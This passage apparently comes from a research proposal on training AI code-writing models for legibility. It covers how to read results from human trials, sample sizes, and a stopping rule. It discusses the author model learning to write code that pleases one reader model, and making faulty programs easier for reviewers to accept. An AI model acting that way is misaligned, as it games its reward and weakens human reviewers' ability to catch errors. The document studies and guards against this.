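Completion times were also hard to measure. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so Borg and colleagues replaced many of the recorded times with the developers' own estimates. Many participants also mentioned the effort of setting up the software or their unfamiliarity with the technology. Short supervised sessions in a ready-made online environment would remove most of this noise, but they would be less like real work.

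The experiment took place in late 2024, when developers still controlled most of what the assistants wrote. We can learn little from its results about programs that an AI agent writes alone, and nothing about training for legibility. It is mainly useful here as a test of the method, because it shows that a randomised trial can have new developers extend inherited code, but that such a trial can easily end up too small.

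### How to read the results

If the reader model and people both do better with the reader-trained model's code than with the correctness-only model's, the benefit of the training has carried over to people. Whether the training was worth doing depends on how well people do with code from the other two author models. If they do equally well with the style-trained model's code, the trainers should use the style reward, which takes less compute. If they do equally well with the starting model's code, the reader-model reward has prevented a decline without making code clearer than before, as happened in mathematics.

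If the reader model understands the code better but people don't, the AI has most likely learned to write code that suits that particular reader. The trainers should end that run and change the reader or its tasks before trying again. But they shouldn't conclude that people haven't improved just because the human result is not statistically significant. With 68 people per group and no observed difference, the 95% interval would extend about seven points in each direction. Ruling out a five-point gain would take about 140 people per group, even if the observed difference were zero.

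People may also do better on small functions but not in whole repositories. The author model might have made each function easier to read by repeating logic that belongs in one shared place, as in the invoice example. To detect this, some participants need to change a real codebase after finding the right files themselves. Such tasks can take hours, so they need a separate trial with fewer tasks per person. If the benefit disappears in that trial, the method may still be useful for short scripts, but the trainers should add reader tasks that span several files before using it on larger software.

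Training should stop if people start accepting a larger share of faulty programs, even if their overall accuracy improves. For example, suppose the share of correct programs that people accept rises from 60% to 85%, but the share of faulty ones they accept also rises from 30% to 40%. In a trial with equal numbers of each, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 72.5%. But at a company where 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers would let through 40 of the faulty changes instead of 30.

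Reviewers save time when they accept correct programs more readily, but they are often needed to catch errors that the tests missed. If an author model makes those errors harder to notice, reviewers will catch fewer of them, and further training with the same reward could make the problem worse.

This stopping rule needs a larger sample than the main comparison because only half of the programs are faulty. Detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 30% to 40% takes about 99 people per group, but detecting a rise as large as the one in the study of misleading programs would take only about 30. After each round, the trainers could therefore compare the current author model with the correctness-only one in a small test with new participants. If people accept noticeably more wrong programs from the current model, training should pause even if the difference is not yet statistically significant,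 and resume only if a larger test shows that the increase was a false alarm.
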